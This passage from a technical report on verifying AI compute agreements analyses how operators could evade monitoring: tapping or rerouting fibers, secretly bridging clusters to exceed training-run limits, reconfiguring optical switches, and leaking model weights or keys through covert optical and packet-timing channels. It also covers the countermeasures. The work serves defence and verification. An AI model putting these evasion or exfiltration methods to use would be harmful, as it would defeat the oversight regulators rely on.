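| Signed readings from inside both enclosures | Could reveal smaller losses if each link is steady | May reveal a careless tap, but not one with a well-adjusted amplifier | May record the tap but cannot stop it |
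| Reflectometer | Finds sharp bends and bad joints; may miss weak taps | Works only if the Verifier controls the test | No protection |
| Brillouin scan | Has found 1 percent taps on short laboratory fibers | Works only if the Verifier controls the test at both ends | No protection |

Against a state that hosts another country's model, encryption with keys that stay inside the enclosures is a much better defense than any of these detectors. Tap detection matters most on links that must stay unencrypted, including those a Verifier wants to read.

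The Verifier's own monitoring fibers on those links also need protection, because they carry a copy of the same data and a thief who tapped one would not weaken the signal on the live link. The Verifier would have to watch the power on the monitoring fibers too, or keep them and their receivers inside a guarded area.

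## Rerouted fibers and undeclared machines

Rerouting changes the connection, unlike a tap, which copies the light and leaves the original connection in place. The operator unplugs a fiber and connects it to a different machine, or extends it to a location that isn't in the records. This doesn't have to cause any loss of light, so a power meter may show nothing unusual.

Petrie and Aarne warn about bridge devices that secretly join supposedly separate clusters. These devices would undermine a limit on the size of training runs. Suppose an agreement allows 10²⁶ FLOP per run, and an operator declares two runs of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on separate clusters. If the clusters exchange gradients, they are training one model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even though each cluster's count is correct.

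Connecting an undeclared machine makes the hardware record incomplete, and nobody counts the work it does. Relaying traffic to another site undermines claims about where hardware is. For example, an operator could move a sealed accelerator to a building that inspectors never visit and run a long fiber back to its old port.

| What the operator does | Claim that becomes false | Effect of encryption with sealed keys | Remaining problem |
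|---|---|---|---|
| Joins two clusters declared separate | The size of the largest training run | Blocks the connection unless the devices have keys for each other | A few compromised devices can pass data across |
| Connects an undeclared machine | All the hardware in the job is on record | The machine receives only ciphertext | Any path that is not encrypted |
| Relays traffic to another site | The hardware is where the operator says | None, if both devices are genuine | Needs delay measurements or inspections |

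### What authenticated endpoints solve

If every sealed device encrypts its traffic and accepts only approved partners, a fiber rerouted to an undeclared machine matters little, because the machine has no session keys.

But a key identifies only a device, not the cable or the building. Two genuine devices complete the same key exchange whether the fiber between them is 10 meters or 10 kilometers long. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that network cards and switches receive information only about directly connected devices, so the network equipment between the two doesn't help much. An unencrypted network has no key to check, and a moved fiber may simply work.

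Some claims don't depend on the route data takes. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to count FLOP by tracking data rather than cables. Each interlock keeps a list of every device whose work could have influenced its data, with a FLOP count for each. It sends this list before any data, and the receiving interlock merges it with its own, keeping the higher count for each device to avoid counting the same work twice when data goes back and forth. A list of a million devices would be about 30 megabytes, which an 800-gigabit port can send in 0.3 milliseconds. If an operator linked two genuine interlocks over an undeclared route, their lists would merge and the combined total would appear in the record.

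Data from an unknown source gets its own entry, with its size and hash. Petrie and Aarne would then require either an auditor's explanation of the data or a delay. They suggest that a delay of even a few seconds might meaningfully slow an attempt to join two runs in parallel. The delay would have to last months to stop an operator from continuing one run under a new name. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 30 months.

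The short delay seems to do little against training methods designed for slow connections. In the earlier example, the clusters exchanged updates every 5,000 seconds, so a 3-second delay would hardly matter. The delay would also require a large buffer, since a fully used 800-gigabit-per-second port receives 300 gigabytes in 3 seconds.

### Why a bridge needs only a few devices

An operator can get around the keys by compromising devices that already hold them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* explains why a small number of compromised devices could be enough to train a model across clusters. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model and averages its gradients internally, as in an ordinary run, so only the averages have to cross between clusters.

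For the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the average is 200 gigabytes, which one 800-gigabit port can send in 2 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds, a single link is fast enough, whether each cluster has 100 accelerators or 10,000. The operator might therefore need to open only one enclosure in each cluster. This weakens a common argument for tamper evidence, that an operator would struggle to open thousands of enclosures unnoticed.

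A compromised device could present the other cluster's gradients as its own work, with a low FLOP count. Recomputing a sample of results might expose this, because the declared inputs would not produce the reported numbers. The sample would have to include results from the compromised devices, so a Verifier should sample most heavily from machines that collect or distribute averages.

Data could also leave an accelerator through its PCIe connection to the server's main processor, which could pass it to other accelerators. That route is slower than a direct link, and the same paper suggests adding further delay. An interlock on the network card would monitor this traffic only if it left through that card.

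Byte counts provide another check. If device A reports sending 500 terabytes to device B, and B reports receiving 480, the missing 20 terabytes may have gone to an undeclared machine or been lost. InfiniBand is designed not to drop packets when a switch is busy, so a 4 percent loss on an InfiniBand network would need an explanation. If B received more than A sent, another machine may have added traffic. A Verifier should compare each pair of devices, because surpluses and shortages can cancel out in a cluster's total. Matching counts don't rule out an undeclared listener, since a splitter can deliver the same packets to two receivers.

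### Dropped, delayed and replayed traffic

Whoever controls the fibers can cut off any sealed device, and encryption can't prevent it. The design therefore has to ensure that they gain nothing by doing so. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate the ones that stop.

Blocking messages to a device could be more useful to an operator. If a regulator lowers the number of accelerators that may work together and the operator blocks the message, the device will keep following the old permission unless it has an expiry date. Petrie and Aarne propose licenses that expire and that state the oldest version of the rules a device may use. With three-month licenses, blocking an update gains the operator at most three months.

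AES-GCM's message counter stops an attacker from replaying old packets within a session. Approval certificates need similar protection, or an operator could present last month's certificate for a larger cluster. Each certificate could include a random number that the device has just generated.

Delay is harder to detect. If an operator holds back an entire encrypted stream for an hour and then releases it in order, the counters and tags still match. A device that has to prove when it sent or received something needs a trustworthy clock and a signed timestamp in the message.

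### The Fixed Set proposal

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the Fixed Set, in which a manufacturer or regulator would choose which chips belong to a pod. Chips in the same pod could communicate with one another at full speed but with other chips only slowly, which would make it difficult to combine pods for a large training run.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version, from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, that limits communication outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. It rates on-chip limits as speculative and limits imposed through external infrastructure as feasible in the near term. It finds no quantitative analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training while allowing other high-performance computing.

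The limit's effect depends greatly on whether it applies to each chip or to the whole pod. If each of 256 chips can send 1 gigabyte per second, and each sends a different part of the gradients, the pod can send all 200 gigabytes in 0.8 seconds. If the whole pod shares a limit of 1 gigabyte per second, the transfer takes 200 seconds. That delay would stop ordinary training across pods, but not a method that exchanges updates every 5,000 seconds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that Fixed Set limits will offer modest benefits in the near term, but says they may quickly lose their effect as distributed training improves.

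Light doesn't identify its sender, so an optical port can't enforce a Fixed Set by detecting a signal. It would need at least four features:

- The port stays at low speed until the device at the far end proves that it belongs to the pod.
- The port repeats this check whenever the light disappears, because someone may have moved the fiber.
- The operator cannot change how the port uses its lanes. Many fast ports can be divided into several slower ones, each with its own destination.
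- Unused ports stay dark, including any spare ports on a co-packaged device.

With a pluggable module, a separate guarantee processor could control these functions from the electrical side. The chipmaker would have to build these functions into the package of an accelerator with co-packaged optics.

Repairs make sealed clusters harder to secure. Hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training. At that run's hardware failure rate, a pod of 256 chips would have a failure about every 10 or 11 days, though not every failure would require a new chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists the secure replacement of broken chips as an open question. An operator might report a working chip as broken, get approval for a replacement, and use the old one elsewhere. Canceling the old chip's keys would keep it out of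 sealed clusters, but someone would have to collect it to be sure that it no longer worked at all.

As an alternative, the same paper describes an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip may communicate with. Such a cap would limit cluster size poorly if each chip needs to communicate directly with only a few others. In Google's three-dimensional grids, each chip has only six neighbors, yet thousands of chips can work on one job by passing data from neighbor to neighbor. A cap would have to cover the whole connected group, which requires a trustworthy map of the connections.

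### Optical circuit switches

Such a map can be difficult to keep for Google's accelerators, called TPUs, because their network changes during normal operation and the switches that change it cannot read the data. *TPU v4* (2023) describes Google's Palomar switch, which uses tiny mirrors that move in milliseconds to direct light from one fiber into another. The paper compares the switch to a plugboard because it lets Google route connections around failed units.

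In the TPU v4 system, copper cables join 64 chips into a cube, with four chips along each edge. Sixteen fibers leave each of the cube's six faces, 96 in total. According to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026), 48 optical circuit switches connect 4,096 chips and assemble a suitable group for each job. Those chips form 64 cubes with 6,144 fibers, or 128 per switch. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) describes the same arrangement through the TPU 8t generation, with jobs of up to 8,192 chips.

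An operator could declare two jobs of 2,048 chips each and then join them with a software command, without anyone touching a cable. *Efficient Direct-Connect Topologies for Collective Communications* (2022) reports that commercial optical circuit switches take about 10 milliseconds to change their connections. The operator could join the two groups, exchange gradients for a few seconds and separate them again, so a daily check of the settings would probably miss the connection.

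The physical wiring puts a useful limit on rerouting, because a switch can connect only fibers that end at it. If two pods share no switches, software alone can't join them, and someone has to move or add a fiber.

A Verifier could ask the operator to freeze the settings, but the operator could then no longer bypass failures or adapt the network to different jobs. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* cites a study of Facebook traffic in which an adaptable network carried about 20 percent more data than a fixed network of the same cost. It also cites InfiniteHBD, a design that puts optical switching into the transceivers. With such transceivers, a port could change its destination even if its cable never moved.

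The alternative is to record every change. One byte per fiber is enough to identify its partner on the same switch, so a complete map of the 6,144 fibers takes up about 6 kilobytes. Deciding who would vouch for the record is harder than storing it.

Google designs the TPUs and the Palomar switch, and runs the data centers. If Google is the Prover, a signed statement from its own control software is only another declaration. A guarantee processor inside a sealed switch could measure the mirror positions directly. This would confirm which ports the switch had connected, but not which machines were at the other ends of the fibers.

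Having the accelerators report their neighbors would probably be better. After each change, the guarantee processors at the two ends of a new connection would identify each other, then sign and timestamp a record of the pair. The Verifier could assemble the map from these records without trusting the switch. Each connection would appear twice, once from each end, so the Verifier could spot a missing or conflicting report. A full TPU v4 system would have 3,072 pairs. The accelerators should exchange no other data until the check is complete. Otherwise, an operator could use the connection and remove it before anyone recorded it.

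Google would need more than software to do this in a way that outsiders could trust. The links between TPUs are unencrypted, so the ports would need new hardware for keys and authentication. Until then, a Verifier would have to rely on sealed switches, supervised cabling and checks of the work itself. Cankaya notes that a wire's location is more robust evidence than packet addresses, and that several taps along a path can help reveal unexpected routing, but Google's links have little light to spare for taps.

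### Measuring distance by delay

Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel through a meter of fiber. Moving a device 10 kilometers away adds 50 microseconds in each direction, or 100 microseconds to the time between a request and its reply. An operator can add delay but cannot make the light arrive sooner, so a fast reply limits how far away the other device can be.

If the answer takes a total time t, and the far device needs at least a time p to process the question, then the length of the fiber is at most

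d = v × (t − p) / 2,

where v is the speed of light in the fiber, about 200 meters per microsecond. A cautious Verifier would use 300 meters per microsecond, the speed in air, because an operator could replace ordinary glass with a hollow fiber in which light travels almost that fast.

An ordinary clock is accurate enough if the same device times both the challenge and the response. A clock that runs fast by 10 parts per million gains only 1 nanosecond over a 100-microsecond round trip, equivalent to 10 centimeters of cable. Measuring the delay in one direction is much harder because it requires two synchronized clocks. If they drift apart by one part per million, they differ by 1 microsecond after one second, equivalent to 200 meters of cable. The operator could also interfere with the messages that synchronize them.

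Variation in the processing time matters more. The next table converts variation in round-trip time into uncertainty about cable length. The first row uses the timestamp precision Cankaya gives for a commercial tap from LDA, and the other rows use round numbers for illustration.

| Variation in the round trip | Uncertainty in cable length | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nanoseconds | 1 centimeter | Timestamps from a specialized tap |
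| 10 nanoseconds | 1 meter | Buffers in the link hardware |
| 1 microsecond | 100 meters | Packet processing in a network card |
| 10 microseconds | 1 kilometer | A response from software |
| 1 millisecond | 100 kilometers | Congestion on the internet |

Creating a digital signature takes too long, and its timing may vary too much, to be part of a precise timing measurement. Distance-bounding protocols therefore leave the signature until after the timed exchange. The two devices first agree on secret random bits. One device then sends a series of one-bit questions, and the other answers each immediately with a bit that depends on the question and the secret. The answering device then signs a record of the exchange. A distant device could answer in time only by having a nearby accomplice guess. If each guess has a one in two chance of being right, the chance of passing 40 rounds is about one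 in a trillion.

Such a protocol could easily expose a relay to a site 10 kilometers away but would be less useful inside a data hall. Moving a fiber to a rack 10 meters farther away adds 100 nanoseconds to the round trip, which fast hardware could detect, but the operator could choose a rack at the same distance. A hidden electronic relay would also be hard to detect. The 60 nanoseconds that a current retimer adds equal the delay of 12 meters of fiber, so an operator could compensate by shortening the cable.

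An operator could also rig the first measurement. If it planned to connect a building 2 kilometers away, it could leave a 2-kilometer coil of fiber in the original link and later replace the coil with the real route. Inspectors would need to check the cable lengths before accepting the first measurement as normal. They could also look for the relay directly, since a fiber to another site has to leave the building and a data center normally has few places where fiber exits.

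Delays can also locate a chip over the internet, though much less precisely, using servers at known locations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that an operator could rent dark fiber (unused fiber on a private route) to make a chip appear closer. If the distance calculation is based on internet cables running twice the straight-line distance, an answer after 6 milliseconds suggests that the chip is 300 kilometers away, but a chip on a direct fiber could be almost 600 kilometers away. The paper recommends many measurements from many servers. Regulators could treat a slow answer as a failure to prove the chip's location.

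### Fiber signatures

Differences in the glass might show whether someone has replaced or extended a fiber. Popp and colleagues used their Brillouin instrument to compare fibers that three companies sold as the same standard type. The fibers' natural vibration frequencies differed by several megahertz. When they joined 6 centimeters of one company's fiber into another's, the short piece was clearly visible in the measurements, with a frequency about 10 megahertz different from the rest. An ordinary reflectometer could not identify the piece or reliably distinguish the three companies' fibers.

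One proposal is to record the signature of an installed fiber and measure it again after maintenance. Another is to make fibers with a secret composition, so that an attacker could not buy a matching piece.

The experiment distinguished suppliers, which is easier than distinguishing two fibers from the same production run, and an operator could buy extra cable from the original batch. Temperature also changes the frequency, by about 1 megahertz per degree Celsius in standard fiber, so a cool aisle and a warm one could differ about as much as two suppliers. The Verifier would have to measure temperature along the cable or look for abrupt changes at a joint. No published test has shown how well this works in a busy data center. With optical circuit switches, the Verifier would also need a separate signature for each section of fiber, because the full path changes from job to job.

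### Seals on connectors and cables

Nuclear inspectors already use optical fiber in seals. They pass a loop of fiber through the parts that must stay closed, so that opening them means cutting the loop or undoing its ends. The COBRA seal contains a bundle of fibers. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibers at random, which creates a pattern of light and dark points. The inspector photographs this pattern and compares the photograph with the seal on the next visit. The Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) sends light around the loop and records when the light stops and resumes.

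A similar loop could hold a data cable in its socket. The data link could also work somewhat like an EOSS seal, because its light is always on. Unplugging the fiber interrupts the light, and the guarantee processor could then record the time and authenticate the far device again. Rerouting the fiber without interrupting the light would be very difficult. At 53 billion symbols per second, light travels only about 4 millimeters during one symbol, so the old and new signals would have to line up to within a fraction of that. But the operator could wait for an ordinary fault, or cause one, and move the fiber then.

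The evidence on passive seals is discouraging. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory defeated many commercial and government seals, often with simple tools. Petrie and Aarne cite the team's paper, *Efficacy of Tamper-Indicating Devices*, on the weakness of older seals. That work covered seals in general, so it doesn't give a failure rate for fiber seals on network cables, and published field data on those are hard to find. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several types of seal with cameras and having outside experts try to defeat the combined system.

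Legitimate repairs would also break many seals. Lambda plans for 10,368 GPUs, the equivalent of 144 racks. At the failure rate Meta reported for pluggable ports, those racks would have about one network connection failure per day. Someone the Verifier trusts would have to supervise each repair, or cameras would have to record it, and a new seal would then have to be applied.

The plan has about 31,000 switch ports. If an operator defeated the seals on two of them to build a bridge, and inspectors examined a random 10 percent of ports in detail, they would have a 19 percent chance of examining at least one of the two. Inspectors would do better to check electronically whether every port still has the same neighbor, and to examine in detail the ports with unexplained interruptions.

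## Hidden optical signals and the fiber port as an opening

Even if a sealed accelerator encrypts and counts all its declared traffic, two gaps remain. The link can carry a second message in some feature the monitor does not measure, such as the exact time each packet leaves. The fiber also lets light into the enclosure, which an attacker could use to probe or disturb the hardware inside.

### Features that can carry a hidden message

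A covert channel needs a sender inside the enclosure, such as modified software or an altered chip, that has access to the data. It also needs a receiver outside that is set up to measure the right signal.

An ordinary receiver measures only the brightness of the light, so a sender could hide a signal by varying the phase (the timing of the wave's peaks), the polarization or the color without changing the brightness. Cankaya and colleagues give phase and polarization as examples of signals that an outside observer could miss. If a transmitter chose between two phases for every symbol, a lane sending 53 billion symbols per second would carry an extra 53 gigabits per second, enough to move 1 terabyte in two and a half minutes.

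Software alone cannot hide a signal in phase or polarization on an ordinary transmitter, which has no separate control for either. The operator would need altered or additional optical hardware. An extra color also needs its own light source, which an operator could supply through an external laser feed. But a ring modulator responds to several evenly spaced colors at once, so the extra color would probably carry only a copy of the same data unless the package also contained a hidden modulator.

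If an interlock reads the data before it is converted to light, the optical hardware after it can only repackage data that the interlock has already checked. The phase channel can then carry unchecked data only if a hidden wire bypasses the interlock, and such a wire is hardest to rule out in a co-packaged device.

An altered transmitter could also hide data in deliberate errors that the receiver's error correction removes. The receiver can repair up to 15 wrong symbols in each block of 544, so the transmitter could send one wrong symbol per block, and a monitor that examines only the corrected data would miss it. The wrong symbol's position conveys about 9 bits, and its value about 10 more. At 19.5 million blocks per second on a 106-gigabit lane, the channel could carry up to 370 megabits per second, although natural errors would reduce this.

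Other channels need only software. A program can choose when to send packets, in what order, and what to put in header fields that have no fixed value. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2013 demonstration that hid messages in padding, the filler that brings short packets up to a minimum length, and 2014 work on hiding messages in packet timing. At 80 percent load, an 800-gigabit link sends about 20 million 4-kilobyte packets per second. Hiding one bit in each gap between packets would leak 20 megabits per second, or 1 terabyte in under five days. Gaps that short would require precise control of the network card, but software alone could produce longer ones.

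| Feature that carries the message | What the sender has to control | What a device that receives and resends the traffic must do to erase it |
|---|---|---|
| Phase, polarization or an extra color | Altered or added optical hardware | Nothing more |
| Slow changes in brightness | Firmware that adjusts the laser or modulator | Nothing more |
| Deliberate errors | Altered transmitter circuits | Correct the errors and encode the data again |
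| Gaps between packets | Software, or the network card for very short gaps | Hold packets and release them on a fixed schedule |
| Order and number of packets | Software | Impose a fixed order and count |
| Header fields and padding | Software | Overwrite them |
| The contents of packets | Software | Cannot erase it without changing the data |

### Checking for altered photonic chips

Because the fastest of these channels need altered hardware, a Verifier would want to confirm that the photonic chips are genuine. *Enhancing Co-packaging Optics Enabled Silicon Photonics Security Assurance Hardware Fingerprinting* (Biswas, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an optical fingerprint. Chipmakers already fill empty areas of a photonic chip with dummy shapes to keep manufacturing even. The proposal is to replace these shapes with arrays of tiny silicon pillars that reflect particular colors. An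 inspector would shine light on the chip and compare the reflected spectrum with a database.

The team simulated more than 100 pillar designs and found that their reflection peaks were at least 20 nanometers apart. They then made 20-by-20-micrometer test samples, whose peaks fell within about 5 to 10 nanometers of the predictions. The samples were not working optical engines.

The fingerprint could help detect a counterfeit chip, but it does not cover the circuits beside it, so someone could add a phase modulator at the design stage and leave the pillars unchanged. Biswas and colleagues also report that chips from the same wafer gave reproducible fingerprints. That helps an inspector recognize a genuine design, but to tell two genuine chips apart, the instrument would have to measure small manufacturing differences between them. In a stacked optical engine, the electronic chip may block the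 inspector's view, so the best time for this check is before assembly.

### How an active warden removes hidden signals

An active warden receives all the traffic on a link, removes features that could carry a hidden message, and forwards the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues trace the idea to the 1980s. Fisk and colleagues later built an active warden in software, and in 2020 Xing and colleagues used programmable network switches to handle 100-gigabit links.

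Receiving the light already removes the physical channels, because the receiver keeps only the brightness level of each symbol and discards the original phase and polarization. The warden then encodes the bits on light from its own laser, timed by its own clock. An extra color might add noise at the photodiode, but it does not appear in the new beam.

A passive splitter only divides the light, so both outputs keep the original phase, polarization, colors and timing. A Verifier could put a more elaborate receiver on the monitoring fiber to look for a phase signal, but could not stop that signal from reaching its destination.

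The converter at the enclosure wall would therefore erase the physical channels even if it did nothing else. To erase the software channels, it would also have to parse packets. For ordinary internet traffic, Cankaya and colleagues would overwrite the sender's temporary port number, the connection's initial sequence number, and session identifiers. The first two together can carry up to 48 bits per connection, so an operator whose data center opened 10,000 connections per second could send up to 480 kilobits per second.

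The warden sets these fields to the jointly generated random numbers described earlier, because an outsider who can guess the values may be able to take over a connection. It sets padding to zero. It must also translate the new values back when replies arrive, which requires about 200 bytes of memory per connection, or about 40 megabytes for the 200,000 simultaneous connections that Xing and colleagues demonstrated.

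Timing is more difficult. Suppose the warden collects packets for 10 milliseconds and releases them at fixed times. On a 100-gigabit link with 200-byte packets, each window can hold up to 625,000 packets. The sender can still choose how many to send, which conveys

log₂(625,000) ≈ 19 bits

per window, or about 1,900 bits per second.

The order of the packets could carry far more. If each of the 625,000 packets belonged to a different connection and the sender could arrange them freely, the order would convey

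log₂(625,000!) ≈ 11 million bits

per window, or 1.1 gigabits per second. At that rate, 1 terabyte would take about two hours. Real traffic would offer fewer distinguishable orders, but a buffer that preserves the sender's order clearly leaves a large channel open. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose sending a fixed number of packets per connection in each window, in an order that the warden sets. The operator could then signal mainly by opening and closing connections.

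### The estimate of 100 bits per second

Even a Verifier that can repeat all the declared calculations cannot predict some outgoing data, such as temperature readings. Cankaya calculates the capacity of a hidden channel in such data by multiplying the number of freely chosen bits in each message by the number of messages per second. If 100,000 GPUs each reported a temperature once per second with 8 free bits, the operator could hide 800 kilobits per second in the readings. Reporting only a single 8-bit average for the whole cluster once per minute would reduce this to about 0.13 bits per second.

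Cankaya estimates that restrictions of this kind would leave roughly 100 bits per second of covert capacity on the data center's outside links. That is 8.64 million bits, or about 1.1 megabytes, per day. At that rate, sending one terabyte of model weights would take around 2,500 years.

The estimate is untested. Cankaya calls his figures informed guesses. He had no data on the traffic that leaves real AI data centers, which he considers the most important unknown in judging whether taps on the outside links are enough. The estimate also cannot hold as long as data can be hidden in model outputs, because the worst-case leak calculated earlier is 40 megabits per second.

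The output channel exists because a Verifier who repeats a calculation has to tolerate small rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues note that many systems can already produce identical results when the same hardware and software process the same batch of requests. A warden could also choose the output tokens itself. The cluster would send it about 50 candidate tokens with their scores, and the warden would add a little noise and return its choice. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the extra communication would add less than 0.02 percent to the time per token, but they have not tested how this method affects the quality of the answers.

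Hardware failures leave a much smaller channel. A 200,000-GPU cluster would have about 96 unexpected failures per day at the rate Meta reported. An operator could convey up to 13 bits by faking a failure partway through an 8,000-token answer and choosing where the answer stops. Using all 96 failures this way would convey about 1,250 bits per day.

Whether a leak of 100 bits per second is acceptable depends on what the operator sends. In Cankaya's threat model, smuggling out 0.01 percent of the output of a 100,000-GPU cluster would take 160 to 320 kilobits per second. The estimated leak is at least 1,600 times smaller. But at 16 to 32 bits per token, it could carry 270,000 to 540,000 tokens of text per day, which would be ample for the conclusions of a secret research project but not for its full output.

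Even a leak this slow could also carry encryption keys. Leaking a 256-bit key would take less than 3 seconds, and leaking the keys for all 1,024 senders in the earlier cluster example would take about 44 minutes. Someone who was already recording the encrypted fibers could then read everything those keys protected. A scheme that relies on encryption therefore has to keep keys away from any software or circuit that can influence outgoing traffic.

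Channels that avoid the fiber can be as fast as this estimate. In Cankaya's survey of ways to send data from isolated computers, radio emissions from memory reached about 1,000 bits per second at 3 meters in a laboratory and 100 at 7 meters. Acoustic and thermal channels were far slower. He considers these channels negligible if the building uses radio jamming and acoustic noise. Without those measures, a receiver hidden near the racks could collect more than his estimate for the monitored links.

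### Light sent in through a fiber

Designers of quantum key distribution (QKD) equipment have long had to consider incoming light. QKD shares a secret key by sending very faint light pulses whose phase or polarization depends on the key. In a Trojan-horse attack, an eavesdropper sends bright light into the transmitter. Some of it passes through the modulator, reflects off a part behind it, and returns with information about the modulator's secret setting. Researchers have demonstrated this attack on QKD hardware, and have also used bright light to control the detectors in commercial QKD systems.

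These experiments do not apply directly to a co-packaged device. In a data link, the modulator's setting is the encrypted data that the outgoing fiber already carries, so an attacker who read it from a reflection would learn no more than by tapping the fiber. Also, the QKD detectors counted single photons, whereas an ordinary receiver accepts outside data by design and relies on authentication tags to reject forgeries.

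A port that is supposed to be off could still leak data. If a guarantee processor disabled the port only by cutting its laser, the data might continue to drive the modulator, and an attacker could supply the missing light. If 0.1 percent of the light from a 10-milliwatt probe returned, the attacker would receive about 620 photons per symbol at 106 billion symbols per second, which by the earlier calculation is readable in principle. The 0.1 percent figure is only an example, and measurements on a working engine would have to replace it. If the laser feed also crossed the wall, the probe light could pass backward through the modulator and out through the feed without any reflection. The guarantee processor should therefore stop the electrical signal to the modulator as well as the laser.

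An attacker could also use strong light to damage the photodiode that checks whether a port is dark, so that it still registers darkness when the port is later lit. A small test light inside the enclosure could regularly confirm that the photodiode still works.

Researchers have studied tampering with microrings in silicon photonic networks, mostly in simulation. Each ring responds to light near particular colors, and a heater keeps it tuned. An attacker who controls the heater could shift a ring towards a neighboring color and divert some of the data carried on that color. The attack requires altered firmware or circuits, although intense light can also warm a ring and disturb its tuning. An attacker would have little data to copy this way in a Quantum-X switch, where each lane has its own fiber, but the attack would matter more in designs that put eight colors on one fiber.

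Photonic accelerators raise a different concern because their light represents the numbers in a calculation, possibly including model weights. Stray light or the power their heaters draw could reveal those numbers. A co-packaged switch does not calculate with light, and if the data is already encrypted when it reaches the optical engine, stray light reveals only ciphertext.

Fiber can also pick up sound, because vibration stretches the glass slightly and changes the phase of the light. Researchers have used this effect to recover speech near a fiber. The technique could also work on fibers from pluggable modules and co-packaged engines. In a data hall, it would mostly record fans and pumps, which might indicate how hard the machines were working. An eavesdropper could usually learn more about the machines' activity from the timing of the encrypted packets.

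Light sent through a fiber port follows the chip's light channels, so an attacker cannot aim it at a chosen register as they could on an exposed chip. Petrie and Aarne warn that attackers could read registers with laser voltage probing, which focuses a beam on individual circuits and measures the reflection. They suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those circuits without first destroying the key.

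### Isolators, filters and power monitors

An optical isolator passes light in one direction and blocks most of it in the other. A magnetic material inside it rotates the light's polarization the same way whichever way the light travels, so light going backward reaches a polarizer with its polarization at the wrong angle to pass through. Cankaya and colleagues include isolators in their gateway so that the Prover can observe the fiber to the Verifier without sending light into the Verifier's equipment.

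An enclosure could use isolators in the same way, because most fibers need to carry light in only one direction. An isolator that blocks 30 dB lets through a thousandth of the backward light. In the disabled-port example, the attacker would need a 10-watt probe instead of a 10-milliwatt one to get the same return.

The Quantum-X Q3450-LD would need 1,296 isolators to cover all its data fibers and laser feeds. Their magnetic material is difficult to build into a silicon chip, so many would probably be separate parts. Each would also weaken the legitimate signal. A loss of 0.5 dB would use more than a third of the 1.4 dB margin in the earlier four-connector example. Ordinary isolators would not work on Google's links, which send light in both directions on one fiber.

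Isolators work well only over a limited range of colors, and very strong light can weaken them, as experiments on QKD components have shown. A filter can block colors the link does not use. A photodiode that faces the outside can detect light traveling the wrong way and alert the guarantee processor. Neither would block or detect an attack that used the normal color, direction and power on an incoming fiber.

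A converter at the enclosure wall would protect the engine more thoroughly, because it would stop all incoming light on the data fibers. The laser feed could not pass through the converter, because it has to deliver light to the engine, so it would need a separate opening. Keeping the laser modules inside the enclosure would avoid that opening.

### Bringing the fiber through the wall

Petrie and Aarne's section on secure enclosures covers openings for coolant but not for data cables. For air cooling, they suggest a metal-coated foam that has no straight path through it and whose shape the device would check with radio waves. For liquid cooling, the tubing could pass through a similar layer, or a closed loop inside the enclosure could transfer its heat at the wall. Designers could try such a layer around fibers, although small cable movements might cause false alarms.

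Later work on AI enclosures does not show whether a particular fiber opening is secure. In jonathan h's hiring post, TamperSec claims that its product prevents nanometer-scale changes to AI chips and lists sensor layers among the parts its engineers design, but this is a general claim about the product. Cankaya and colleagues cite Happel's 2026 description of TamperSec as an example of a tamper-proof enclosure but do not examine the enclosure's cable openings.

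A fiber needs only a small hole. The bare glass is 0.125 millimeters wide, or about 0.25 with its usual coating. Ignoring the gaps between them, all 1,296 coated fibers from the Q3450-LD would fit in a circle 9 millimeters across. Connectors need much larger openings, so designers could seal short lengths of fiber permanently into the wall and put the replaceable connectors outside.

The wall around the fibers could contain a conductive mesh like those in tamper-responsive enclosures. Götte and Scheuermann (2026), in *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, monitor such a mesh by sending electrical pulses along its traces and examining the reflections. This is the electrical counterpart of the optical reflectometer described earlier. The shape of the reflections depends on the whole trace, so it can reveal changes that a measurement of total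 resistance would miss.

Designers could run the fibers sideways between two overlapping layers of mesh, so that a straight tool pushed through the outer hole would hit the inner layer. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect* describes a simpler version in a commercial device for storing cryptographic keys, which has baffles behind its vents to block inserted objects. The fibers would need to curve gently, because tight bends lose light. Light would still follow the fibers around these curves, so the isolators and filters would remain necessary.

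Fiber has one clear advantage over copper at the wall, because glass does not conduct electricity. Manuals.plus' *ecx rf devshield defense shield cabinet manual* instructs installers of a radio-shielded cabinet to pass fiber through metal tubes called waveguides, and never to pass wires or other metal through them. An empty round tube blocks radio waves below a cutoff frequency of about

176 / d gigahertz,

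where d is its inner diameter in millimeters. A 10-millimeter tube therefore blocks frequencies below about 18 gigahertz, and a 3-millimeter tube those below about 59. Glass inside the tube lowers these limits somewhat. A wire through the same tube could carry much lower frequencies out, and so could a fiber cable with metal armor. An all-glass link could thus help contain the radio emissions that Cankaya surveyed.

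Outside the wall, the fiber still needs protection along its route. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for AI facilities that face the most capable state attackers. When traffic from the systems that hold protected model weights leaves the secure area, it must travel through hardened conduit with alarms, even if it is encrypted. Openings for services such as power and ventilation must preserve the perimeter's integrity, and the racks holding these systems need radio shielding.

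Thiergart and colleagues would also physically limit outgoing bandwidth, so that weights could not leave quickly even if other protections failed. A limiter that only counted packets would not restrict a phase signal on the same fiber. To restrict hidden optical signals too, the limiter would have to receive the light and send only the permitted data on a new beam.
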